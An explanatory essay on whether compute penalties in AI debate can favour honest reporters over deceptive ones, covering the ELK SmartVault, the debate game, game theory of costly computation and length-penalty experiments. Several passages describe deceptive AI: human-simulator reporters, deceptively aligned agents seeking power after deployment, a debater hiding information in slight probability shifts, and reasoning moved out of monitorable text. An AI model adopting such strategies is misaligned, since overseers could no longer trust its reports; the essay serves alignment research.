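# Whether compute penalties in AI debate can favour honest arguments over deceptive ones

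## Honest reporters, deceptive reporters and the debate between them

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot check. Two models argue, and a judge, who may be a human or a weaker model, decides who won. A compute penalty is a term in a model's training objective that lowers its score as it uses more computation. A false story seems to take more work to defend under questioning than a true one, so training that penalises computation should favour the true one. The strength of this argument depends on who has to compute what. Two older ideas, a thought experiment about a vault and the debate game itself, help explain why.

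### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is a predictor, a model that takes a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to a human.

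The footage looks equally good whether the diamond is safe or someone has swapped it for a fake or hacked the camera. A search over plans too complicated for people to follow can select a plan that involves such a swap or hack. Extra cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them because a capable enough system may find a way around those too.

Still, the predictor could not forecast the footage correctly unless something inside it reflected the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives no formal definition of knowledge and keeps to cases where hardly anyone would dispute the word. It aims for a reporter, a second output on the same model that reuses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

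The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy scenes. A weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is clumsy, and people can see what happened and label the scenes. The hope is that the reporter will still answer truthfully in scenes that people cannot understand. But two very different reporters do equally well on the easy scenes.

To define the two reporters precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which others. The honest reporter, which they call the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the human's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator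 searches the points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match.

The deceptive reporter, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Two worlds from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a post on a contest for solutions to the problem, show how the two reporters differ. They are the first and last rows below, and the middle row adds a theft in plain view. In each row, the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

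| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber hacks the camera, then takes it | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two rows with confidence. The reporters agree on those rows, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The reporters differ on the third row, but a person who labels it from the footage writes "yes", which rewards the human simulator. Equal loss is therefore the favourable case for the honest reporter, because if the labels contain systematic human mistakes, the human simulator can copy them and get a lower loss.

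Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside and ask what could make training favour one reporter over the other when both have the same loss. If training minimises the loss plus another term, that term alone determines which reporter scores better. The term could be a compute penalty, which helps only if the direct translator computes less than the other reporter.

### The debate game

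In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge who knows less than the debaters picks the winner, following an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". Whatever reward one debater gains, the other loses.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the point that does most damage to the other's case, so the exchange follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. The judge has to settle only the last point on that path, rather than compare everything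 about the two places.

All this rests on the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, the best strategy for both debaters should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

A mathematical example from the same paper shows that the judge may need to do little work, but the debaters may need to do a lot. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some large number *x*, and she also states the count below *x*/2. If her total is false, her count for the lower half or the upper half must also be false, and Bob points to the false one. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and they continue until a single number is left. This takes about *n* rounds for numbers of *n* binary digits. The judge does some additions and one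 primality test of that last number.

Bob, however, has to know which half is wrong. To do that he needs the correct counts over a range of 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers, and the best method the paper cites still takes time of roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup>. A lying Alice can make up a total and then make up halves that add to it. She will lose, but she will use very little compute, while Bob will use an enormous amount to win. This does not matter in the 2018 theory, where the debaters have unlimited computing power and no penalty for using it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later identified the assumption of unlimited computing power as a limit on the whole framework, because the honest strategy has to be able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Once compute is penalised, it is no longer enough for it to be "harder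 to lie" in the sense that it is harder to win by lying.

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge alone was right 59.4% of the time, and when the players chose the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain came from making the liar name its false digit in advance. When the liar could switch digits during the debate and win with any wrong one, accuracy after debate was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

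This is decent evidence that holding a liar to one story makes lying harder, but not evidence about how much compute lying takes. Both players ran the same amount of search per move (10,000 simulated continuations), and the researchers credited the liar with a win if any of the nine wrong digits worked, without counting the effort of trying all nine. The players could also choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The equal search fits the theory, since Irving and colleagues want the debaters roughly matched in strength and suggest giving both the same weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. If one debater is much stronger, it may get away with lies that the other cannot refute.

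Christiano and colleagues think that debate alone would not be enough to protect the SmartVault, even if it worked as well as anyone could hope. Debaters could argue over whether someone hacked the camera, which would help the human who labels the scene miss less. But debate improves human understanding through steps that people can follow. Gradient descent, the procedure that trained the predictor by adjusting it bit by bit to reduce its loss, is not restricted to such steps, so it may pick up some kinds of knowledge with far less computation. An attack that uses such knowledge would fool even a very well-advised human. It would also get past the human simulator, which is supposed to be a reporter that imitates such a human. For this reporter, the Alignment Research Center has in mind a model that imitates the end point of a long process in which AI helps people to train further AI, which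 then helps them in turn.

The LessWrong post *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* disputes this. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is a related method that breaks hard questions into easier ones.) According to the post, a well-designed scheme would either require enough computation to get a robust reporter or use debate to choose the vault's actions, with the human judging arguments about each plan. The first suggestion gives up something Christiano and colleagues wanted, a method that costs only slightly more than training the unsafe system. The second seems a reasonable answer to the vault example, but it is unclear how well a system that acts only on plans it can defend to a human would compete with one that lacks this restriction. In both cases, the disagreement is largely about how much computation people will pay for.

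The proposal to penalise computation uses debate mainly to make false answers require a lot of computation, though the judge may well learn something from it too. The reporters themselves are the debaters. Each looks for contradictions in the other's answers, and training penalises both for the computation they use.

### Three things called deceptive

So far "deceptive" has meant the human simulator, which is an odd use of the word because the human simulator has no plan to mislead anyone. Most of its answers may be true, and its mistakes are the ones a person would make. It may never compute where the diamond is, since it can use the footage the predictor predicts and ignore everything else in the predictor. Before any questioning, it needs the compute required to imitate human inference.

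A dishonest debater is one that defends a wrong answer. Researchers often assign this role, as Irving and colleagues did in their experiment with digits, because if an honest player can beat any liar, then honesty is the best strategy. But in the game Irving and colleagues propose for training, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. How hard it is to defend a wrong answer depends heavily on what objections the opponent can find. An experiment with assigned liars measures that difficulty, but it doesn't show whether training would produce a liar when nobody assigned the role.

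Other models plan to mislead. Christiano and colleagues mention the "deceptively aligned" agent, which pursues its reward during training and seeks power once deployed. Such a model need not say anything false in a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debater that wins with acceptably accurate claims but chooses among them to serve a hidden aim. In the paper's formal model, the debater reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors, so the debater can shift each report slightly without losing. These shifts carry information about a matter outside the debate, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for discrepancies that persist across rounds. That check gives the judge more work but leaves the debater's sampling work in each round unchanged, whereas a compute penalty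 needs roughly the opposite.

An argument about how much compute one of these needs may not apply to the others. A model that works out the truth and then decides how to hide it probably does all the computation the honest model does, plus the planning. If so, a compute penalty counts against it, but that doesn't show the penalty counts against the human simulator, which can skip working out the truth. Likewise, questions that catch a human simulator in contradictions may do very little to expose a schemer whose statements are accurate. Christiano and colleagues expect techniques that solve their problem to help with deceptively aligned agents too, because both problems call for a training term that favours an honest model over a dishonest one with the same loss. They may be right that both need the same kind of tool, but which model uses less compute has to be worked out separately in each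 case.

### The argument in six premises

The argument is clearest when the honest reporter is the direct translator and the deceptive one is the human simulator. It requires the following.

1. **The penalty measures the computation that matters.** A reporter reuses work that the predictor has already done, and a charge might fall on that shared work, on the reporter's own answers or on the debate that follows.
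2. **The deceptive side is not too much cheaper at the start.** Nothing in the SmartVault case guarantees that the direct translator is the smaller of the two, and it may be by far the larger.
3. **Questioning adds more to the deceptive side's cost than to the honest side's.** The questioning may consist of consistency checks, which compare a reporter's answers across several questions or situations, or of cross-examination, which puts questions to a copy of a debater that has not seen the later part of the debate. If the honest side is already cheaper, this premise can fail and the conclusion may survive, so long as questioning does not wipe out the lead.
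4. **The addition exceeds any initial advantage.** Lying might become ten times as expensive and still be the bargain. How much cheaper is "too much cheaper" in premise 2 depends on the size of this addition.
5. **The honest side can still afford to refute.** Bob's trouble with the prime numbers is one warning. Another is the obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many steps that even an expert opponent cannot afford to find the flaw.
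6. **Training finds the cheaper strategy.** Gradient descent does not compare every possible reporter and keep the best. An honest reporter with a lower total cost could exist, and training could still settle on a human simulator because that was easier to reach.

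## What a compute penalty charges for

Anyone designing a compute penalty must first decide what to count. "Size" and "compute" can mean at least five things: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the description length (the length of the shortest text that completely specifies the model), the running time per answer, the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the visible reasoning a language model writes before it answers, and the amount of computation used in training.

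A model can be very small by one of these measures and very large by another. For example, two machines might both report how many primes there are below any number up to a billion. One is a short program that tests the numbers one at a time and writes down each prime it finds. The other is a table of answers that its builder filled in by running a similar program once.

| Measure | Counting program | Table of answers |
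|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A handful | A billion stored counts |
| Description length | About a dozen lines | About a dozen lines (the program that fills the table) |
| Running time per answer | Up to a billion tests | One lookup |
| Visible tokens | Up to about 50 million primes | One number |
| Training cost | None | A billion tests, once |

Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor that models the world atom by atom may also have a short description, because every atom obeys the same few laws, but a huge number of nodes to work through. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) develops a theory of games with costly computation in which the "complexity" of a strategy can be its running time, memory use, program size or some mix of these.

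The argument for penalising debaters is about running time. A liar supposedly has to do more work on each answer to keep it consistent with all the others. A penalty on parameters or description length would not measure that work, and such penalties are a separate proposal with their own counterexample.

### The penalty and the cap

The appendix to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the penalty in a few lines of pseudocode. Training tries to minimise

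answer loss + λ × running time,

where λ is a weight that sets how much a unit of time matters. The pseudocode uses λ = 0.1. The running time is the time on the clock between the moment the reporter receives a question and the moment it answers.

The penalty counts only computation done after the predictor has finished, so it covers what the reporter does with the predictor's conclusions but not the work of reaching them. Christiano and colleagues also describe a version that includes the predictor's work. The reporter then receives only the random numbers from which the predictor builds its picture of the world, and has to recompute any part of the picture it uses. This change favours whichever reporter needs less of the picture, so two penalties on "running time" could rank the same two reporters differently.

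Suppose the direct translator has loss *L*<sub>D</sub> and running time *T*<sub>D</sub>, and the human simulator has *L*<sub>S</sub> and *T*<sub>S</sub>. The direct translator gets the better score when

*L*<sub>D</sub> − *L*<sub>S</sub> < λ(*T*<sub>S</sub> − *T*<sub>D</sub>).

If the two reporters have equal losses, the faster one wins at any positive weight. If the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies some of the labellers' mistakes, the direct translator can win only if it is faster, whatever the weight. For a loss difference of 0.02 and a weight of λ = 0.1, it has to be faster by more than 0.2 units of time.

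Raising λ to overcome a difference in loss between the direct translator and the human simulator can also favour a reporter that says "yes" to everything, which takes almost no time. If the direct translator needs 5 units of time, its penalty at λ = 0.1 is 0.5, so the reporter that always says "yes" scores better unless its loss is at least 0.5 higher. The penalty can therefore break ties and near-ties between reporters that answer well, but a λ large enough to outweigh the loss will tend to select reporters that hardly answer at all.

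Christiano and colleagues mention the alternative of capping how much computation the reporter can do. Suppose the direct translator needs 60 steps and the human simulator needs 90. A cap of 100 has no effect on the choice between them, a cap of 75 rules out the human simulator, and a cap of 50 rules out both. Someone who sets a cap therefore has to know roughly how many steps each reporter needs, whereas a penalty favours the one that needs fewer steps even if nobody knows the numbers. If the human simulator needs fewer steps than the direct translator, a penalty favours the human simulator, and no cap can exclude it without also excluding the direct translator.

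One advantage of caps in debates is that computation below the limit carries no penalty, so a debater that can make its case within the limit has no reason to hold back. Game theorists have studied both caps and penalties for decades. Halpern and Pass trace the study of players with bounded computation to Neyman in 1985, and the study of players penalised for the complexity of their strategies to Rubinstein in 1986.

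### When the honest debater gives up

Halpern and Pass begin with a one-player game. The player receives a random odd number that is *n* binary digits long and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. If computation costs money, then for large enough *n* the work costs more than the extra dollar for a right answer, so the player should give up.

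An honest debater under a compute penalty faces much the same choice. Let winning pay 1 and losing pay 0, and charge each debater λ for every unit of computation. Suppose the honest debater needs *C*<sub>H</sub> units to make its case, and that it wins if it makes the case and loses if it says nothing. It gets 1 − λ*C*<sub>H</sub> for arguing and 0 for silence. Silence is better as soon as

λ > 1/*C*<sub>H</sub>.

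If the honest case takes 600 units, the limit is 1/600, or about 0.0017. The limit is lower if the honest debater has some chance *q* of winning without arguing, because arguing then adds only 1 − *q* to its chance of winning. In that case, the honest debater stops arguing at λ = (1 − *q*)/*C*<sub>H</sub>.

The debate about counting primes shows how low this limit can go. Bob needs roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps to find the false half of Alice's count. For numbers of 100 binary digits that is about 10<sup>15</sup> steps, so λ has to be below about 10<sup>−15</sup> for the search to be worthwhile for him. A lying Alice who makes up her counts might get through the debate in 10,000 steps, so her penalty at that λ would be a negligible 10<sup>−11</sup> or so. Hard questions need a much lower λ than easy ones, so a single value for all debates will be too high for some or too low to matter in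 others.

### Two debaters and two charges

With two players, the penalty also changes how their interests relate. If the honest case still takes 600 units, the dishonest case takes 200, and λ = 0.001, the penalty for arguing is 0.6 for the honest debater and 0.2 for the dishonest one. The honest debater wins whenever it argues. If only the dishonest debater argues, it wins, and if neither argues, the judge guesses at random. Each cell below lists the honest debater's expected score first.

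| Who argues | Each debater simply pays its charge | Total | Each debater pays its charge to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 and −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Only the honest debater | 0.4 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Only the dishonest debater | 0 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Neither | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Without the penalties, debate is a constant-sum game, in which the two scores always add up to 1 and one debater's gain is the other's loss. The penalties make the total vary from 0.2 to 1, and both debaters score higher in a silent debate than in a full one. If the same two debaters met repeatedly, both could benefit from saying very little, which would leave the judge to guess.

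Even in a single debate, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the dishonest debater stays silent, the honest one does better by staying silent too, which avoids the 0.6 penalty but risks the judge deciding wrongly. The dishonest debater then does better by arguing, which makes it worthwhile for the honest one to argue, and the dishonest one is then better off silent again. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both randomise. The honest debater argues 60% of the time and the dishonest one 20%, and the truth wins 76% of the debates. The honest debater would always argue and always win if the penalty weight were below 1/1,200, and would never argue if it were above 1/600.

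*An Approach to Bounded Rationality* (Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, 2007) studies constant-sum games in which each strategy has a cost, and compares them with games in which each player pays that cost to the opponent, as in the last column of the table. The scores in that column add up to 1 again, so the debaters can no longer both gain by going easy on each other. The payment a player receives depends only on the opponent's strategy, so switching its own strategy changes its score by the same amount as before. The equilibria are therefore the same, and in the example the honest debater still argues 60% of the time.

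Ben-Sasson and colleagues used this equivalence to prove that penalising players for their choice of strategy preserves some useful properties of constant-sum games. Simple learning rules still converge to equilibrium, including one where each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. This is mildly encouraging for training debaters under a penalty, although real debaters choose among far more strategies than anyone could list in a table.

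Ben-Sasson and colleagues' proof requires each player's cost to depend only on that player's own strategy. They note that it would not cover players who rent computers and pay for the time they use, if the opponent's choice affects that time. Debates with questioning are similar, because a question from one side makes the other side compute. If the charge for that computation were credited to the questioner, the questioner could gain from any question that took a lot of computation to answer, so it matters who is charged for an objection.

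Another of their examples, about computer chess, suggests that a built-in advantage for the truth may not survive a compute penalty. Two players compete for $100,000, and each can buy a basic program for $10,000 or an advanced one for $50,000. White wins 55% of games when both use the basic program and 51% when both use the advanced one. An advanced program beats a basic one 93% of the time if White has it, and 87% of the time if Black has it. So White has the edge in every comparison. But the advanced program costs an extra $40,000 and adds only 38 points to White's chances, worth $38,000, while it adds 42 points to Black's, worth $42,000. White therefore buys the basic program, Black buys the advanced one, and Black wins 87% of the time. Under a compute penalty, the outcome likewise depends on how much extra computation adds to each side's chances. Even if a judge leans towards the truth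 in every evenly matched debate, the liar may be the only debater who gains enough from more computation to justify the penalty.

A game may have no equilibrium if it penalises randomising. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors, where a fixed move has a complexity of 1 and a random one a complexity of 2. Against an opponent who plays randomly, a fixed move does just as well as a random one and has a lower penalty, so a player would switch to it. But the opponent could then switch to the move that beats it. They prove that equilibria exist if randomising carries no penalty and some other natural conditions hold. This is probably a minor worry for language models, which randomise anyway when they pick each token.

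### Why builders end up counting tokens

A standard language model writes each token with one forward pass, a single run through all its layers. For a given length of text, every pass takes the same amount of arithmetic, so a one-word lie takes as much computation as a one-word truth. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this problem beside their pseudocode, where they say that the penalty works only if the reporter's parameters control how long it takes to answer. They add that one would normally calculate the time from the architecture and the input rather than measure it, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. They do not say what architecture the reporter should have.

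One simple way round this is to use reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The model controls how many tokens it writes, and each token requires a forward pass, so the length of the reasoning is a rough measure of the model's running time.

A compute penalty only roughly tracks the work behind an answer, partly because training can move that work into the weights. Looking up a number in a table of primes takes one step because the table's builder did the work beforehand. Halpern and Pass similarly count the work of running a strategy but not the work of finding the best one, which they consider reasonable when players have enough experience of the game. Training provides a lot of that experience. A debater that has met the same objection thousands of times may have a reply ready, true or false, and hardly need to reason. A penalty would presumably affect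 lies more when each debate is about a new situation, because the liar can't have prepared its answers.

Visible reasoning can also leave out work that the model does while writing it. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a method that moves parts of the reasoning into latent states, which are vectors the model computes internally but does not put into words. Such a model can write far fewer tokens without a matching drop in computation, so a penalty on tokens would reward the move to latent reasoning.

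### Length penalties in current training

Researchers have tried many length penalties since 2025, mostly to make reasoning models cheaper to run. The experiments below show what happens when training penalises a model for the length of its written reasoning, but none of them is a debate, and no model in them has to defend a lie.

The simplest scheme gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts λ for every token. *Selective Latent Thinking* reports a test of this on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with λ = 0.005, so 200 tokens cancel out the whole reward for a correct answer. On a set of school maths problems, the average response fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 within 50 training steps, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward, correctness minus the token penalty, still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21. The model gained reward by giving up accuracy for shorter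 responses, much like the honest debater that saves computation and accepts a worse chance of winning.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) explains why a fixed penalty tends to have this effect. If accuracy rises with length and the reward is accuracy minus λ times length, the reward peaks where one more token would add exactly λ to accuracy, so the model stops while more reasoning would still help. The paper suggests rewarding length early in training and penalising it only once accuracy has levelled off. In *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), researchers tried three penalty weights and found that the heavier ones reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. They think the penalty first removes redundant reasoning, which is easy to cut, and then removes reasoning that the model needs.

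*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) penalises length only in correct answers. A wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets 1 − α*f*, where *f* is between 0 and 1 and grows with the answer's length relative to other correct answers to the same question. Because the weight α is below 1, a long correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut tokens by about 50% on school maths problems with similar accuracy, by 30% on a harder set with a 1% loss of accuracy, and by 16% on the AIME, a mathematics competition, with a slight gain in accuracy.

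A debate could use the same rule and give the winner a reward of 1 − α*f* and the loser zero. An honest debater that would win by arguing and lose by keeping quiet would then always argue, however much computation it needed. Comparing lengths within each question would also reduce the problem of using a single λ for easy and hard debates. But a liar that loses would receive no penalty for its computation, so the penalty would distinguish only between winning strategies. Arora and Zanette also know the correct answers to their maths problems, whereas a debate has to rely on the judge's verdict. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) needs known answers too, because it raises the penalty while accuracy is above a set level and relaxes it when accuracy drops below. It is hard to see how to do that on questions whose answers the supervisors cannot check.

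Protecting correct answers is not always enough to preserve accuracy, either. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, with a penalty on responses longer than the median, applied only when all eight of the model's responses to a question were correct. After 200 steps, the median length of its reasoning on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 681 tokens to 230. Accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.3% on questions of that kind, and from 77.9% to 58.8% on AIME problems, which were not part of this training.

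Other researchers have shortened reasoning without such losses. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) uses a compute cap that cuts off responses at a fixed length. It reduced length by over 70%, with better accuracy than earlier shortening methods, and the paper attributes the usual losses to poor reinforcement learning rather than crude penalties. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports 64.3% shorter reasoning and 5.7% higher accuracy from a penalty that falls mainly on steps that add little to the model's confidence in the correct answer. These results make it likely that a careful penalty can leave an honest debater able to make its case, at least where much of its reasoning was padding. They are weaker evidence about debates where the honest case needs a long calculation.

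Whether anyone can still rely on the shortened reasoning is a separate matter. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models under three kinds of pressure. One was a cap that cuts responses off. Another gave the model a target length in the prompt and charged it for missing the target in either direction, so that padding could pay as well as trimming. The last compared each response with others to the same problem and favoured the shorter correct ones. (They also mention an earlier experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, where models under a penalty on word count learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words for a counter to go by.)

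They measured faithfulness by how much the written reasoning helped another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. They measured monitorability by whether a reader of the reasoning could tell that a planted hint had changed the answer. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, but in one it rose from 29.8% to 33.1%, although the reasoning was 65% shorter. Monitorability mostly held up. When the hint was about what the user wanted to hear, the monitorability score, which has a maximum of 1, never fell by more than 0.08. When the hint was a misleading remark in a medical question, heavy compression lowered the score more, in one model from 0.87 to 0.62. Some of the shortened reasoning no longer mentioned the remark, and some mentioned it as support for a conclusion the model claimed to have reached on medical grounds.

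Anwar and colleagues found a modest decline of a similar sort. They had another model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability, and the combined score on the science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

The cause of the lost faithfulness matters more for debate than the size of the loss. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that it came mainly from models no longer answering the same question consistently, and less from what their reasoning left out. When one model predicted diabetes from patient records, its answers had almost always followed the patient's glucose level. After it was trained with target lengths in the prompt and tested with a target of 1,000 tokens, its answers matched its own most common answer 83.5% of the time, down from 99.4%, although its reasoning still named glucose as the main risk factor. On some other tasks, models trained this way became more consistent,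 so shortening the reasoning does not always have this effect. But a consistency check treats contradictions as a sign of lying, so an honest debater that a length penalty had made inconsistent would fail it too.

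## Whether the honest reporter is cheaper before any questioning

Suppose someone asks the reporter one question about one scene, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and nobody compares the answer with any other. Christiano and colleagues start from the intuition that simulating a person's reasoning about the footage is much more work than looking up something the predictor has already found.

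The human simulator's work is hard to reduce because a person's beliefs depend on one another. Whether a person concludes from footage of a diamond that the diamond is there depends on what they think about robbers, cameras and doors, so even one answer involves the whole model of human belief. The simulator also has to infer causes from effects. Going from causes to effects is easy in a Bayes net, because each variable can be given a value once the variables it depends on have theirs. The simplest exact way to infer causes is to list every combination of values and keep those that fit the footage, but a toy human model with only 44 yes-or-no variables has about 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> combinations. Practical methods take shortcuts, but they still have to search for an explanation of the footage, and the direct translator can skip that search.

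The same intuition applies to a penalty on complexity, or description length. The human simulator must contain a human model, a method of inference and a way to extract the footage, while the direct translator only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. Christiano and colleagues suggest increasing this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question, such as which locations contain diamonds. A translator for that question needs only a few definitions, but a human simulator still needs the whole human model.

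### What happens as the predictor grows

The human simulator's size depends on the human model, which stays the same when someone builds a bigger predictor. The direct translator's size depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from the human's. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translator needs a definition of a person in terms of solid bodies. If the predictor represents molecules, the translator also needs a definition of a body in terms of molecules, and there may be further layers for atoms and fields. With enough layers, the definition of a person becomes longer than a complete description of how people think.

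Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not very realistic, and that nobody could add layers forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect, and they find it plausible that a translator for existing neural networks would already be quite complicated.

One attempt to rescue the complexity penalty gives the translator some credit for its size. A translator has to contain a lot of information about its particular predictor. It might, for instance, decide whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which works only if those variables have the right meaning in that predictor. A human simulator only has to find the footage, so it works with many different predictors, and training could penalise it for that. The counterexample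 is a human simulator that spot-checks the predictor before each answer and outputs nonsense if the check fails. It works with exactly one predictor and does hardly any extra computation. It has to store what the predictor should look like, but that takes little space if the predictor follows a few simple laws repeated many times.

Running time raises a similar problem. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10<sup>13</sup> variables, answering almost any question may mean looking at a great many of them, which can take a long time even if each look is quick. Suppose, for illustration, that the human simulator needs 10<sup>9</sup> steps. The direct translator is then faster only if it can answer by looking at fewer than one in 10,000 variables. If the predictor becomes ten times bigger, the limit falls to one in 100,000.

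How many variables the translator has to read depends on how the predictor stores information. If there is a variable for each point in space, the translator can answer a question about the pedestal by reading only the variables for points near it, however large the rest of the net is. But the Alignment Research Center points out that a predictor could instead keep a list of claims in some internal language, where the place of each claim depends on what else the predictor added and in what order. The translator would then have to search for the claim about the diamond, which would probably take longer in a longer list.

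### A comparison in the Game of Life

To make the argument precise, Christiano and colleagues restate it in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Some patterns persist under these rules, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally across the grid.

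The people in this imaginary world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. When the five-cell pattern crosses from one block to the next, one count falls by five and the other rises by five, and people conclude that an object, which they call a D, has moved. Their whole theory consists of five such objects, A to E, two vague categories for everything else, "active" and "stable", and rules of thumb, such as that an active region emits a D on 2% of steps.

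The predictor uses the real rules. It keeps a probability for each possible history of the grid and discards the histories that conflict with the counts so far. The reporters answer questions about the probability that a D is at a given place and time.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes from the predictor | The possible cell histories | The possible cell histories |
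| What it does with each history | Checks whether the cells at that place and time form a D | Works out the counts people would see, then which histories of objects would explain them |
| What it reports | The total probability of the histories that contain a D there | The probability people would give to a D being there, averaged over the histories |

The direct translator's check is trivial for a five-cell object. If people instead care about much larger objects, such as spaceships of a million cells, the translator has to store the whole pattern and compare every cell, so the translator's size and running time both grow in proportion to the number of cells. The human theory hardly changes, because a huge spaceship is still something that moves at a certain speed. Christiano and colleagues also assume people's observations become coarser as the objects get bigger, so the time needed to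 explain the observations grows more slowly than the number of cells.

For example, suppose the translator takes *n* steps to check an object of *n* cells, and the human simulator takes 10,000 × √*n*. For five cells, the translator takes 5 steps and the simulator about 22,000. For a million cells, the translator is still ten times faster. They take the same time at 100 million cells, and at 10 billion the simulator is ten times faster. The simulator is eventually faster under any formula in which its time grows more slowly than *n*, but the size at which this happens depends entirely on the numbers in the formula.

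The crossing point may well be very far out. The human simulator in the pseudocode goes through every possible object history for each cell history the predictor considers possible. The number of object histories rises steeply with the number of objects and the length of time, so 10,000 could be far too low. The translator may also not have to compare every cell. If patterns that almost match a spaceship are rare, checking a few hundred random cells would give nearly the same answers. The human simulator could take shortcuts too. The example shows that the honest reporter can be slower in a world with completely clear rules, and Christiano and colleagues claim only that this is possible.

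### Work the predictor has already done

The counterexample about running time assumes that the human simulator uses a fixed amount of compute. A simulator of one tired guard might, but it would get some training labels wrong if the people labelling the scenes know more than the guard. In one training scheme that Christiano and colleagues consider, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene truthfully.

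Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator uses number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 checks those, finds nothing wrong and reports that the diamond is safe. To match the operator's label, the human simulator has to imitate an observer who checks all hundred. If the operator can combine any three weaknesses, there are 161,700 combinations to check. The predictor has already worked out which weaknesses the operator used, and the direct translator can use that result without repeating the search.

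This advantage may grow with the predictor, since a better predictor solves harder problems and the direct translator can use the solutions without computing them again. The advantage depends on a penalty that excludes the predictor's work, as the basic running-time penalty does. It also requires scenes that are hard to work out from the footage but that the predictor has worked out. An encrypted message probably doesn't meet this last condition. If the operator encrypts a message and the question is what it says, the human simulator doesn't have enough compute to find out, but the predictor probably can't either, so the direct translator has no answer to look up.

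Christiano and colleagues therefore doubt that ordinary training scenes would be hard enough. Even with hard scenes, some other change to the human simulator might save more time than switching to direct translation. Still, they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones, and they leave open the possibility that a clever set of scenes would make the direct translator clearly faster. They have no general method for creating such scenes. If they had to act at short notice, they would ask highly skilled labellers to invent scenes that require as much computation as possible from a bad reporter but are easy for anyone who knows what happened.

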